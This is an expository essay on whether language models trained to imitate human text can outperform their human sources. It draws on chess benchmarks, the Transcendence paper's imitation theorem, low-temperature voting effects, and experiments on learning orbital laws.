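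In whole games against Stockfish's five weakest settings, the model came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. It came last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, though it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. On Lichess, where it played people and programs, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Stockfish searches equally well from any starting position, while human players also rely on memorised openings, which they can't use in Chess960. If so, the model and human players both play worse from unfamiliar positions.

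General-purpose language models seem to depend on them more heavily. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that such models play decently in positions like those probably in their training data, but that their moves get much worse and are much more often illegal as the positions become less familiar. It concludes that the models lack a robust representation of the board.

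Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, argues that language models with extra chess training rely on memorisation. Tang trained KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves, nearly all from Lichess puzzles. On 300 checkmate puzzles requiring 600 moves in total, KinGPT found a correct move 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for ChessGPT, a model with 3 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on games, puzzles and writing about chess. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT scored 70.3 percent and C1-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters, scored 53.6 percent, though not on exactly the same puzzles. KinGPT can only solve chess puzzles, and Tang infers that the larger models' impressive scores come largely from matching patterns.

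That is a fair criticism of puzzle scores as evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that the models memorised their answers. Tang kept the test positions out of the puzzle training, so KinGPT could not have learned their answers there, and recognising patterns that lead to forced checkmates in new positions is a large part of what chess players mean by skill. Another version of KinGPT looks much more like a case of memorisation. It trained on only 54,681 positions from Stockfish's games, long enough to go over each one thousands of times. It solved 2.2 percent of the puzzle positions and made legal moves in only 28 percent. But the version trained on puzzles alone had about 244 times as many positions, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the amount and type of data.

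Tang's results on wording are harder to explain away. ChessGPT's developers had reported that the model's accuracy rose from 26.5 to 71.4 percent when they told it how many moves away checkmate was. In Tang's test, the same kind of hint raised accuracy only from 27.9 to 30.5 percent. For RedPajama, the general model the developers had used to build ChessGPT, the hint reduced the share of legal moves from 19 to 3 percent. A player who understood the position would be unlikely to make more illegal moves after being told that checkmate was near.

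### How well general-purpose models play

GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's skill at chess surprised people in September 2023 because OpenAI had released it as a model for writing English. Carlini gave it the text of a game, with Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen named as the players, and used whatever move it wrote next. The model beat Carlini, a casual player, and made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at around 1700. It was still predicting games, not trying to win them. When White brought out the king on the second move, a terrible opening that people play as a joke, the model brought out its own king too, as human opponents often do.

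Many chat models played worse. Carlini found that GPT-4 could not finish a game without making several illegal moves. For their LLM Chess benchmark, Kolasani and colleagues had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The 29 models without special training for reasoning won 0.7 percent of their games on average and lost 72 percent by failing to produce a valid action in the required format. Qwen2.5-Max followed the format well enough but drew 29 of its 30 games, usually because it had not checkmated its random opponent within the 100-move limit. The 15 reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, won 45 percent. Only o3, on its medium setting, won every game.

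The format of the test may explain part of this. LLM Chess lets a model retrieve a picture of the current board and a list of legal moves, but does not provide the earlier moves. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played well only when it had the full text of the game. A chat model might likewise have learned a fair amount about chess from game records but be unable to use it in a conversation about a board.

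In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models both the position and the full record of the game. Each pair of eleven leading models as of February 2026 played 40 games. The models got no list of legal moves and had up to four attempts at each move. The ratings don't show how the models would do against people, because they are set relative to the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 1325, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash with 1297, o3 with 1009 and GPT-5.2 with 933. Gemini 3 Pro's rating lead of 316 over o3 means that it should score about 86 points in 100 games against o3. The three Claude 4.5 models were near the bottom, between 122 and 236.

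According to Stockfish's evaluation of the games, the models were roughly level in the opening, and the gaps between them widened in the middle of the game. The weaker models also made most of their illegal moves late. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five extra attempts per game to find legal moves, often more than ten, and typically only 10 to 20 percent of these were in the first half of the game. Many of the illegal moves failed to get the model out of check. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think memorised openings partly explain why the early moves went better.

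We would expect this widening if the weaker models had little besides stored sequences and the stronger ones had something that still worked when those ran out. But small advantages also add up in games between people, and opening moves alone seldom decide a game, so some widening would occur anyway. Starting the games from 20 popular openings hardly changed the ranking, but the models' training data presumably includes a great deal about those openings, so this did not test the models in unfamiliar positions.

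An overall rating also doesn't show which skills a model lacks. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) has 3,500 questions in five categories, ranging from identifying legal moves to evaluating positions. The models it tested had persistent weaknesses in all five, including the basic rules.

The most recent of these ratings are also the closest to a human scale. In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen rated OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro at 2201 in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Both companies now have newer models. The ratings use the Lichess scale, on which the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in blitz, a fast form of chess. By the Elo formula, Gemini-3.1-Pro would score about 5 points in 100 games against that grandmaster. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini-3.1-Pro avoided a serious mistake 89 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol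 87 percent. At those rates, a model would make four or five serious mistakes in a 40-move game.

Each model played only 32 games, four against each of eight engines, partly because a game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost more than $15. A player rated 2071 should score about 7.5 points in those games, and a player rated 2201 about 10. The margin of error, by Kolasani and colleagues' formula, is roughly 175 rating points either way for both models. The results are therefore too imprecise to establish that Gemini-3.1-Pro is stronger, but both models are clearly far below grandmasters.

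Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. Bhaskar and colleagues rated their chess-playing language model, QUEEN, at 2697, while *CHSM8* (2026) rated it at 2354 from a different set of games. *CHSM8* also rated two programs at 2001 and 2021 from their games against Stockfish, but both then lost head to head to programs that the same method had rated at about 1900.

### What chess ratings imply about next-token prediction

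The current language models with the best ratings reason at length before each move and have had reinforcement learning as well as next-token prediction. They play well above the level of an ordinary player. A rating of 1550 was already better than about half of the players on Lichess in bullet, an even faster form of chess. But nobody can tell from these ratings how much of the skill comes from predicting text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is better evidence on that question because it answered without any reasoning, though OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions. Karvonen's models are the clearest evidence because their only training was next-token prediction.

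A chatbot's poor chess is weak evidence of a general limit on what models can learn by predicting text. Qwen2.5-72B has more than 1,400 times as many parameters as Karvonen's larger model, yet it won none of its 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Both models were trained to predict the next token, so that training method cannot explain Qwen's failure. Qwen more likely failed because chess made up little of its training text and the benchmark presented the game in a form it could not handle.

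Skill at chess is also a poor predictor of skill at other games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also ran a poker tournament among most of the same models. GPT-5.2, fourth at chess, won the most money, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best chess player, lost money overall.

None of these models has surpassed the players in its training data. Karvonen's training games had an average player rating of 1690, and Karvonen considers the model weaker than that. The general-purpose models have almost certainly read many games by grandmasters, yet play worse than grandmasters. Someone who believes in the ceiling can accept that a network builds a board in its activations and still maintain that the network will play no better than the people whose games it learned from.

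## The argument that an imitator cannot beat its source

The ceiling argument holds that a system trained to imitate people cannot outperform them. Most people who make it rely on an intuition about copying, but a short theorem supports them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word to mean that a model scores higher than every individual source of its training data. The paper mostly argues that this can happen, but its Proposition 1 gives conditions under which it is impossible.

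### The proof

Suppose k experts produce the training data. An expert here is anyone whose choices end up in the data, however weak. Given an input x, such as a chess position, expert i chooses an output y, such as a move, with probability fᵢ(y|x). For each input, one expert makes the choice that goes into the data, and every expert is equally likely to be the one. The source distribution is therefore the average of the experts' distributions:

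f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

The model minimises the cross-entropy loss, with unlimited data and no restriction on what it can compute, so it matches the source exactly and the trained model is f̄. Each choice earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test inputs. Then

R(model) = R(f̄), because the model matches the source

R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ), because expected reward is linear in the probabilities

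(1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ), because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it

"Linear" means that mixing two distributions half and half also mixes their expected rewards half and half. Suppose one player finds the right move in 90 percent of chess puzzles and another in 50 percent. A perfect imitator of the two plays like each of them half the time, so it scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 percent, which is better than the weaker player but worse than the stronger one. Adding eight more players who score 50 percent to the data lowers the imitator's score to 54 percent.

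This limit is tighter than the ceiling argument requires. The imitator scores exactly the experts' average, and it equals the best expert only if all of them are equally good. In the example of the two towers, a model that gave Ann's, Ben's or Cara's estimate at random would have an average squared error of 30, which only just meets the weak standard. Averaging the three estimates would reduce the error to 4, but the imitator picks one person's estimate at a time. A bigger network or more text wouldn't help, because the model in the proof already learns perfectly.

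### What the proof assumes

The proof is valid, so a model can outperform its sources only if at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. Under each mechanism that might let a model do this, one of those assumptions fails.

| Assumption | Mechanisms that drop it |
|---|---|
| The model samples from exactly the distribution it learned | Low temperature, search |
| Each expert is equally likely to have made the choice, whatever the input | Specialisation |
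| The training data cover every kind of input in the test | Recombining what different people know |
| The experts alone made the data | Better sources than people, self-play, checkable rewards |

Zhang and colleagues go on to drop the assumption about sampling by lowering the temperature so that the model favours its most likely option. They keep the assumption that experts are equally likely on every input, but note that a model might outperform its experts without it. That assumption is unrealistic for ordinary text, since people write mostly about what they know.

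The coverage assumption is harder to justify. The proof needs every possible input to have some chance of appearing in training, but most chess positions after about move 15 occur only once in a collection of games, if at all. On an input that no expert ever faced, the model has to extrapolate, and its guess could be worse or better than the average of what the experts would have done. Zhang and colleagues say that extending the theory to reasoning will require dropping this assumption.

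Cunningham shows in a separate model why extrapolation matters. A person observes some facts and writes them all down, and a program learns from what she wrote. If the program starts with the same prior expectations as she did, it ends up with the same beliefs and so answers every new question as she would. If she writes down only some of her observations, the program does worse on average. But a program with different prior expectations would extrapolate differently from the same facts, and it would beat her where its expectations fit the world better than hers.

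The last assumption is that the experts alone made the data, but Proposition 1 does not require the experts to be human. If some of the data come from a chess engine, we can count the engine as another expert. The theorem still holds, but the limit is no longer a human one.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives conditions for three ways a model can outperform its sources while only imitating them. Removing errors works if different experts' errors are uncorrelated, and selecting the right expert works if experts mostly stick to their own subjects. Combining experts' knowledge requires training data with varied wording and enough examples of such combinations. The paper says its framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

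### A task with two steps

In Proposition 1, each choice earns its own reward, while a chess game or a proof takes many choices that succeed or fail together. Suppose a task has two steps and earns one point only if both are right. Expert A always gets step one right and step two wrong, and expert B does the reverse, so both score 0. The training data contain the same number of attempts by each expert.

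A model that sees only the current step, and not what came before, gets step one right half the time, because half of the recorded choices at that step are right. The same is true of step two. The model therefore completes the task 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time, when it copies A at step one and B at step two. This beats both experts, even though the model samples exactly from what it learned.

The advantage disappears if the model's input includes its own first step. Only A gets step one right, so after a right first step the model continues as A would and gets step two wrong. After a wrong first step it continues as B would and gets step two right, but the attempt has already failed. The model therefore scores 0, like the experts. Proposition 1 gives the same result if we treat a whole attempt as one output, because half of the model's attempts then copy A's and half copy B's, and none of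 those succeed.

A model might also identify only roughly whose attempt it is continuing. If it assigns probability q to A after a correct first step, it completes the task (1 − q)/2 of the time. That is 1/4 when q is 1/2, but only 1/20 when q is 0.9. Better imitation lowers the success rate here, and training favours better imitation because a model predicts the next step more accurately if it can identify who is acting. Choosing the most likely option each time wouldn't help a model that recognises A, because its most likely second step is A's mistake.

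Real models pick up such clues. Karvonen used probes to distinguish strong players from weak ones, and Zhang and colleagues report that their chess model's activations reflect the identity of the two players. We therefore shouldn't expect a language model to combine an opening expert's skill with an endgame expert's just because it was trained on games by both.

An imitator can also become worse than all of its sources over a long series of choices. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* relays Yann LeCun's argument that each token a model samples moves it slightly further from the human text it learned from, and that the model then continues from its own output as if a person had written it. If it wrongly writes that a queen has been captured, it goes on to analyse a game without that queen. A model that erred on 1 percent of moves would get through only about two thirds of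 40-move games without an error.

A perfect imitator would not drift, so this argument applies to real models, not to the theorem. Its strength depends on whether a model can notice and correct its mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that people also misread positions and then fix their analysis. The reader who had raised the problem replied that ChatGPT almost never found the error when asked whether its illegal moves were legal. That was in 2023, before models routinely wrote out long chains of reasoning.

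### Predicting a text and producing it

Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in April 2023 to answer people who think a model has no use for abilities that the writers of its training text lacked. He argues that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, as in "8633, 89, 97". The writer chose 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8633 to predict 89, which is much harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky uses the example only to illustrate the point, and doesn't expect language models to factor products of large primes.

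The results section of a scientific paper, like the lab result in the hospital report, can be harder to predict than to write. An author may spend hours on a passage, but a model has to predict each of its tokens in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make. She can play the part convincingly without being as error-prone herself.

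These examples are consistent with Proposition 1. Its proof defines an expert as a rule that turns the input the model sees into probabilities for the output. By that definition, the writer of the list is an expert who always answers 89 when shown 8633. The same person might be unable to find two long primes chosen by somebody else if shown only their product. Proposition 1 limits the model to what the writer put on the page, which may include answers the writer could not have worked out from the text before them.

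The theorem therefore supports the claim of a human ceiling only where the writer and the model start from the same information, not where the writer had help that the model lacks, such as an instrument, a laboratory result or hindsight. A chess player choosing a move sees the same game as the model, so Yudkowsky's examples give no reason to expect a model trained on human games to play better than the people who played them.

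Cleo Nardo, whose forum post records the claim made at the housewarming party, gives a case in which the source itself is superhuman. The internet contains many games between copies of the chess engine Stockfish. To predict those moves as well as possible, a model would have to play chess at Stockfish's level, even though a person put the games online. Nardo suggests imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, with humans as the parts of it that touch the keyboard. In the two-step task, the model did worse when it had information about whose attempt it was continuing. Here that information would help, because a heading that names Stockfish as both players is evidence that the moves won't include human mistakes.

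Yudkowsky and Soares give a more ambitious example in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, in which a model is trained to predict Tycho Brahe's records of Mars. On most nights, the model could do well by assuming that Mars will move about as far as it did the night before. But roughly every 26 months, as the Earth overtakes it, Mars appears to slow down and move backwards for some weeks. A model that had only the simple rule would make large errors when Mars changes direction, so training would reward working out when that happens.

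Brahe could record the turns without explaining them, because he only had to observe them. His records were also precise enough that a better theory would predict them more accurately. Johannes Kepler, who inherited them, gave up on a circular orbit for Mars because its predictions were off by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He later found that the orbit is an ellipse. A model trained on the same records would have had a lower loss if it predicted positions using ellipses instead of circles.

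### Whether training finds what it rewards

All of these examples concern what training would reward. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that a model could surpass its teachers "in principle", and treat whether present methods and data are enough as a separate question. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic says that the best possible solution to a training task tells us very little about what a given system will do. Another sees no reason to think that a network of realistic size, with a realistic amount of text, could ever predict that well. Some web pages explain the RSA encryption system with worked examples, and a model would have to break the encryption to predict all of them perfectly.

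The critics also object to Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". One of them argues that human brains predict too, and that the task of predicting everything a person will see has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be false to call one task harder than the other if both had to be done perfectly, but said the post compares the training task with the ability humans actually have. On that reading, the post refutes the idea that training stops rewarding improvement at the human level, though a network could still stop improving long before it reached that level.

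Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment much like the Brahe example. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and turned the positions of the planets and the sun into sequences totaling about 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On solar systems that weren't in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (an R² above 0.9999). A high R² is easy to get here because planets barely move between observations, but the model's squared error one step ahead was also about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position.

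Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned Newton's law of gravity by training it a little further on examples of the correct gravitational force, then having it predict the force elsewhere. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They reasoned that a model that already represented masses and distances would need few examples. The model's predictions for our solar system were poor, even after training on 1 percent of the true forces.

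They then took the model's force predictions for five separate samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. It found a different formula each time, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple program, which predicted each force from the two most similar cases it had seen. The formula search recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions in all five samples.

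A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the model may have failed because the positions alone don't reveal the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two correct force values from each test system. They then trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula search still returned nonsense.

Vafa and colleagues got related results with Othello. Models that nearly always predicted legal moves did not rely on the full board when they learned new tasks. When the researchers trained one of these models to write out the board, it often got discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept little beyond what it needed to predict legal moves. Li and colleagues' experiments show that an Othello network can use a representation of the board for the task it was trained on, but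 Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that we should not expect this to carry over to other tasks.

### Kepler without Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins have no more in common than those for distant bins, so the network has to learn from the data which positions are close together. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points in the trained model. A model that cannot represent distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

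Liu and colleagues trained transformers on plain numerical coordinates instead. At first, small errors built up as a model continued an orbit, and the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. The researchers then varied how many past positions a model was given, and used linear probes to look in its activations for the shape of the ellipse and the gravitational force. The table shows the approximate R² of the best probes.

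| Positions the model can see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

With 100 positions, the model apparently fits an ellipse to the whole path and continues it, as Kepler would have done. It cannot do that accurately with only two positions, but they are enough to work out the planet's location and velocity, from which the next position can be calculated using Newton's law. Liu and colleagues conclude that limiting the network to two positions makes it compute the gravitational force.

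This is only a partial answer. The researchers knew which law they were looking for and restricted the model in a way that suits that law, and a probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. They also did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a model applies the law to a new task. Another of their results matters more for the Brahe example. Models that were given more positions fitted ellipses and predicted orbits more accurately, so training to predict orbits favored Kepler's solution over Newton's.

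That is less surprising than it sounds, because a single planet circling a sun follows an ellipse, and someone who knows the ellipse and the timing can predict the planet's position without knowing about gravity. Newton's law is valuable because it also covers falling apples, tides and the pull of planets on one another. Learning such a general law would not help a model predict simple orbits if it were trained only on those. It might help a model trained on text about all of these things, but neither experiment tests that.

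The results still support half of what Yudkowsky and Soares conclude. Brahe did not know that orbits are ellipses, so a model that fitted ellipses to his records would go beyond what he knew and predict the position of Mars better than he could. The results don't support the hope that such a model would go on to find the deeper law, and on that point Misra's doubts about relativity look reasonable. Even fitting the ellipses would be harder with Brahe's journal than with simulations, because Vafa and colleagues' model learned from ten million solar systems and Brahe observed only one. He also recorded directions in the sky as seen from a moving Earth, rather than coordinates on a map of the solar system.

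Vafa and colleagues also tested three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got 450 positions of a planet, with the correct force for ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The instructions said the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must appear many times in the training text of all three models. These are 2025 models and the test covered only five solar systems, but the results show that a model can be trained on text containing a law and still fail to apply it when the prompt doesn't mention it.

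### Two questions about Venus

Even if training produced a model with a better theory of the planets than any astronomer has, the model might not reveal it when asked. Cunningham compares the question "where will Venus be on June the 16th?" with the beginning of a report, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". In the training text, a person answers the question using whatever theory people have, while the report continues with Venus's observed position. A model that predicted both kinds of text well would therefore give the human answer to the question and the better answer in the report.

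Proposition 1 applies to both prompts but sets a different limit for each. The model is limited to what an astronomer making a forecast could say when it answers the question, and to what an astronomer who has already looked could say when it completes the report. If we only asked the model questions, we would conclude that it had reached a human ceiling. Cunningham adds that if scientific records contained a pattern that no scientist had noticed, the model would answer no when asked whether it knew of one, because a scientist would. Its predictions of new records might still follow the pattern, and people could find the pattern by collecting those predictions.

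The example is hypothetical, and in 2023 Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model beat people because it had better prior expectations. A milder version of the same effect appears in chess, where Karvonen's model played below its ability when it predicted that the players were weak.

A model called talkie was trained in nearly the way these thought experiments describe. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the training text came to 260 billion tokens and included books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. The article reports that talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships, railroads and penny novels. A writer in 1930 might well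 have given the same answers. But by Cunningham's reasoning, the model's answers to questions would sound like 1930 whatever it had learned. Having it continue a table of measurements from the period would be a better test.

Rewording a prompt as a report helps only where something other than human judgment determines how the text continues, as in astronomers' logs and laboratory reports. Human judgment determines how most advice, argument and analysis continues, and it also determines the moves in records of human chess games. However we word the prompt, the most likely continuation of a human game is the move a human would play.

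## Cancelling the errors of many players

A model that always plays the most likely human move can beat every human whose games it learned from. Players who err in a position often make different mistakes, so the most common move can be better than a typical player's move. Making a model play the most common move takes no further training, only a change to a setting called temperature.

### How temperature works

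A chess model gives every move a probability, and the program that runs the model picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Temperature adjusts them first. If the model gives move i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program plays it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the moves. At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities, which is the case that Proposition 1 covers. Lower temperatures favour the likelier moves, and as T approaches 0 the program always plays the likeliest one.

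Suppose 40 percent of players find the best move in some position, and 15 percent choose each of four different blunders. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly plays the best move 40 percent of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the chance rises to 0.40²/(0.40² + 4 × 0.15²), or 64 percent. As T approaches 0, the chance approaches 100 percent, even though most of the players blunder.

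If the other 60 percent all make the same blunder, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, four different blunders | Chance of the best move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 16% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players are equally good in both cases, and the model has learned equally well. Low temperature favours common moves, so it helps only where the common moves are also good. It also suppresses good moves that are rare. If 5 percent of players see a brilliant sacrifice and a larger share prefer another move, a model at a temperature near 0 will almost never play the sacrifice.

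Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform even a single expert it learns from, if that expert usually plays the best move but sometimes picks one at random. Suppose a player picks at random 30 percent of the time in a position with 30 legal moves. The best move then has a probability of 71 percent and every other move has 1 percent, so a low temperature removes nearly all of the player's errors.

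### Voting and Condorcet's theorem

Playing the most likely move amounts to holding a vote among the players in the training data. In a blog post about their paper, Zhang and colleagues imagine a beginner playing in an auditorium full of people rated 1000, who all shout the move they would make. The beginner plays whichever move is loudest. Each person blunders now and then, but it is rare for most of them to make the same blunder at once, so the beginner plays better than any of them.

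The classic result about such votes is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, from 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives its conditions: an odd number of voters choose between two options, and each is independently right with the same probability p, which is above one half. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and adding voters brings it ever closer to certainty. With three voters, the majority is right with probability

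3p² − 2p³

If three voters choose independently between two options and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single voter. In chess, the best move can win with less than half the votes because there are usually more than two options.

Independence is the condition that most often fails. Suppose every position offers two moves, and players find the better one 60 percent of the time on average. If 60 percent of players find it in every position, the majority vote of a large enough group is almost always right. But if 90 percent find it in half of the positions and only 30 percent in the other half, the vote is right half the time, which is worse than the average player.

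*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that three language models made trading calls on the same shares, and each was right about 60 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9 percent of the time, but it was right only 59.9 percent of the time because the models were nearly always wrong on the same calls.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether low temperature could make a chess model play better than every player it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormer, on human games from Lichess played between January and October 2023. (*Chessformer* (2026) describes a different design, used in the newest version of Maia, a chess program discussed below.) They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games up to 1300, and a third on games up to 1500.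 The models learned by predicting the next character of the game record, which included the result but not the players' ratings. They were not given a board or the rules.

Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the Stockfish engine (1, 3 and 5). A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. To put the results on the Lichess scale, the researchers had Stockfish play several hundred games on the site against Maia programs. The three levels received ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142, respectively.

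At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. A player rated 1000 would have been among the strongest in the training data of the model capped at 1000. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 points in 100 games against such a player. The models outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 predicts.

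This refutes the general form of the ceiling argument, because a system that learned only by imitating people played better than all of them. Lowering the temperature gave it no information about which moves are good, so all its chess knowledge came from imitating people. Anyone who still believes in a ceiling has to explain why it would hold for a particular task, for example because most people make the same mistakes at it.

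However, the models surpassed only weak amateurs. A rating of 1500 is about average on Lichess, so the first model learned from below-average players and reached an average level. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert, or that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. The mechanism supports their view, because each move that wins the vote is one that many ordinary players would make, and the model's only advantage is making such a move every time.

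The vote is also partly hypothetical, because the model has to estimate how players would vote in the many positions that none of them faced. ChessFormer's success suggests that the model could do this reasonably well.

### Where the improvement came from

To find out how low temperature helped, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish's level 1. For each of the model's moves, about 38 a game, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1. Stockfish then estimated the model's chance of winning after each move.

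| | T = 1 | T = 0.75 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning | 37.8% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
| Plays Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Plays one of Stockfish's top three | 44.0% | 47.8% | 54.3% |
| Plays one of Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 60.4% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature produced an average gain of 2.15 percentage points from a single move, and the model can gain again at every turn. The gains were uneven, with relatively large ones in a small number of positions, some above 5 points. This fits how weak players usually lose, by playing sensibly for a while and then blundering. A vote helps most when many of them would blunder in different ways.

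The model's moves still differed from Stockfish's first choice about 70 percent of the time, and a third of them were outside Stockfish's top five. Low temperature made the model less likely to make blunders that lost games, but the move that players rated below 1000 choose most often is often mediocre.

### Why the third model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 did not exceed that rating because its training data were less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that random slips don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The player rated 2000 would then know things that the player rated 1500 doesn't, and no vote among players rated 1500 can supply that knowledge.

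To test this, they sampled a million games from each set of training data and looked at positions with more than 100 recorded choices. For each position they calculated the entropy of the players' moves, scaled so that 0 means everyone plays the same move and 1 means players choose evenly among all the legal moves. They expected the average entropy to fall as the rating cap rose, and it did.

This only weakly supports their explanation. Positions that occur so often come mainly from openings and endgames, so the measurement leaves out most of the middle game. Stronger players may also agree more because more of them find the best move, not because they share more mistakes. Only shared mistakes make a vote fail, and entropy cannot distinguish them from agreement on the best move.

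All three models ended up near 1500, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size has trouble playing much better, whatever games it learns from. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) makes this plausible. The team started from the three ChessFormer models and Karvonen's model of the same size, and trained copies further on the games of individual grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen. The average rating in those games was 2817. Karvonen's model, which had learned from games without a rating cap, was the best starting point, so the training data did matter. But even the ten grandmaster copies made from it, always playing their most likely move, scored only 58 to 66 percent against Stockfish's weakest setting.

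Illegal moves account for some of this, because a single one lost the game, and 13 to 22 percent of games ended that way. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, the five best copies averaged 77 percent, still far below what a grandmaster would score. These networks imitated grandmasters too poorly for low temperature to raise them to grandmaster level.

Frisoni and colleagues also object to averaging many players because it suppresses rare but effective strategies. They built a model that uses two of five grandmaster networks at a time, depending on the position. It scored up to 3 points better than a network made by averaging the parameters of all five, so averaging reduced performance only slightly in their test.

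### Do the Maia networks play above their level?

The idea for ChessFormer came from Maia, a set of chess networks that imitate human players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes the original nine, which play without search. Each learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating range, with the ranges running from 1100 to 1900. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that every Maia plays above the range it learned from. They compare the weakest to "a committee of 1100-rated players" whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

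The evidence for the weakest Maia is consistent. Lichess has listed its blitz rating as 1459, and the book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives 1487. Its Lichess ratings at other speeds have ranged from 1520 to 1576. However, Lichess lists a blitz rating of 1686 for the Maia trained on players rated 1900, well below its training level.

These ratings depend on who chooses to play against a program. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, by a different team with a similar name (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), reports a more controlled test. The team had several programs play blitz on Lichess against people of all levels, always using the Maia network closest to the opponent's rating.

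| Maia network | Rating on its Lichess profile | Performance in the controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on players rated 1100 | 1459 | 1251, against opponents rated about 1100 |
| Trained on players rated 1900 | 1686 | 2138, against opponents rated about 2500 |

The weakest Maia is above its training level in both columns, by 359 points in one and 151 in the other. The strongest Maia is above its training level in one column and below it in the other. It scored about one point in eight against players rated above 2400, and a rating estimated from such lopsided games is rough. So the claim that every Maia outplays the players it was trained on is well supported at the bottom of the range but unsettled at the top.

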